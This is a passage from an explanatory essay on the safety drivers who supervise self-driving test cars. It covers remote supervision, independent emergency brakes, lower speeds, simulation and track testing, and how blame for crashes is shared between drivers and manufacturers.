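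Training may not make up for what a remote driver is missing. Europe's Rail's *D38.1 Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) describes a course for people who drove trains remotely in a European research project. They quickly learned the basic skills but still had trouble with situational awareness, judging distances and braking to stop at the right place. The report suggests more focused training or better equipment. A car can stop in a much shorter distance than a train, but its driver also has to steer and deal with pedestrians and other traffic.

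Companies also have a strong incentive to give one person several cars to watch. Suppose one person supervises four cars, and each needs that person's full attention for one minute an hour, at random times. When one of the cars fails dangerously, there is about a 5% chance that the supervisor is already attending to another. For a car that fails dangerously every 10,000 miles, the supervisor can miss at most one failure in 50, so this arrangement would miss too many even if the supervisor never made a mistake.

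It makes sense to keep the safety driver on board, with a full set of controls, until the car can reliably bring itself to a safe stop. Even someone in the car can't steer around an obstacle with only an emergency stop button, which is all some of Tesla's monitors had.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the driver

An independent emergency brake can wait much longer than a person before intervening. *The Safety Shell* (2023) defines the "last safe intervention time" as how long a car can stay on its planned path before it must begin an emergency response to avoid an unreasonable risk. The first version uses automatic emergency braking as that response.

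In the stopping example, an automatic brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only about 26 metres to stop the car. It can wait 1.5 seconds after the car should have begun to slow, whereas the safety driver can wait only 0.2 seconds. The brake can therefore prevent the crash without interrupting most correct driving, which would give the company both safety and data.

The brake must be independent enough to work when the main system fails. If both rely on the same camera and the camera misses a pedestrian, the brake will miss the pedestrian too. Separate sensors would help, but Templeton points out that an add-on system is bound to be worse than the main one, or the company would use it to drive the car. So it may raise many false alarms. He also warns that drivers may look away more if they expect a beep whenever something is in front of them.

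The benefit could still be large. Suppose the safety driver misses 2% of dangerous failures and the emergency brake prevents 80% of the resulting crashes. Together they would miss 0.4% of dangerous failures. If half of the driver's misses happened after dark and the brake prevented only 40% of those crashes, the figure would be 0.8%. That is still better than most training programmes could achieve, provided the brake doesn't make the driver less attentive.

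Lower speeds help most when a hazard appears suddenly. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, the car will reach the child before a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time touches the brake. At 20 mph, the same driver would stop with about six metres to spare. The company would also have to make the car start braking earlier to give drivers time to see whether it will brake.

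Restricted routes can keep an immature car away from schools, unlit roads and difficult turns, but the company then learns nothing about how the car handles them. It will have to add them to its routes eventually, and should expect new kinds of failure when it does.

A company can also find more failures before it tests on public roads. For example, a reader named Dan, commenting on Templeton's article, suggests parking a fire engine on a private track and having a person drive a sensor-equipped car towards it at various speeds and in different light. Engineers could then check whether the software recognised the fire engine in every recording, without relying on a safety driver to prevent a crash.

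Another commenter, Michael DeKort, goes much further and argues that developers should do at least 99.99% of the work in simulation. He says that learning to handle dangerous situations on public roads would mean repeating them thousands of times, which would cause many casualties. He also thinks most simulators in use in 2018 were not good enough for this.

DeKort was objecting to Templeton's argument, in defence of developers, that simulators and test tracks can't replace real roads. Templeton also points out that every improvement from road testing goes into the whole fleet, whereas a learner driver's practice improves only one person's driving. Koopman, who is much more critical of the industry, also expects testing to need highly skilled safety drivers "indefinitely".

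Some road testing is probably unavoidable, but this doesn't justify any particular test. Even if a company needs to find out how its car behaves in real traffic at night, it doesn't necessarily have to do so at 40 mph, with the emergency brake off, before the car can recognise a fire engine on a track. Before asking a safety driver to guard against the risk, the company should have to explain why it can't answer its question more safely.

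A more radical option is to let the person drive and make the computer the backup. De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, reports a simulator experiment with 91 people. Some supervised automation, while others drove themselves, with automation ready to take control if an eye tracker detected that they were distracted. A company could use this arrangement to collect sensor data or test an emergency function, but it would still need safety drivers to test how the car drives a whole route.

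### Who should take the blame

If a company puts a safety driver in a situation that nobody could handle, the driver may still be blamed for the crash. Koopman calls this a "moral crumple zone". The driver absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, protecting the company that built the car and planned the test. Koopman wants lawmakers to avoid blaming people for crashes that begin with a fault in the technology.

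Hindsight makes it easy to blame the driver. Investigators can stop the video at 53 metres and say that the driver should have braked, but the driver had seen the car stop correctly from that distance many times and had a fifth of a second to realise that this time was different. A video also makes the driver look careless for hitting something in plain view. Yet when Victor and colleagues tested drivers in a car that would not brake for an obstacle, more than a quarter crashed while looking at it.

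The reply is that the company pays a safety driver to supervise a car she knows is unfinished, among road users who never agreed to take part in the test. She can keep her phone in her bag, watch the road, follow the rules on when to take over, and refuse to drive when she is too tired. If she does none of these things, it is reasonable to hold her responsible, as the court did after the Tempe crash.

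Both arguments are sound because they concern different responsibilities. The driver is responsible for watching and for acting when she reasonably can, and the company for making sure that a driver who does this will usually succeed. If she was on her phone when the car swerved into the next lane within a second, she broke an important rule, but putting the phone away might not have prevented the crash.

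Investigators could find out whether other trained drivers would also have crashed by putting them through the same failure in a simulator without warning. If two out of 100 crashed, the original driver's own performance would probably be the main explanation. If 60 crashed, the company had relied on her to do something that most trained people can't, and punishing her would leave the next driver in the same position.

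Koopman proposes that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one, and make the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. For a prototype with a safety driver, lawmakers would still have to decide how the manufacturer and the safety driver share responsibility. A sensible rule would bar the manufacturer from blaming the safety driver for missing a failure unless it can show that she had enough time, information and control to prevent the crash. The manufacturer would then have a good reason to measure, before the test, whether she will have enough of each.
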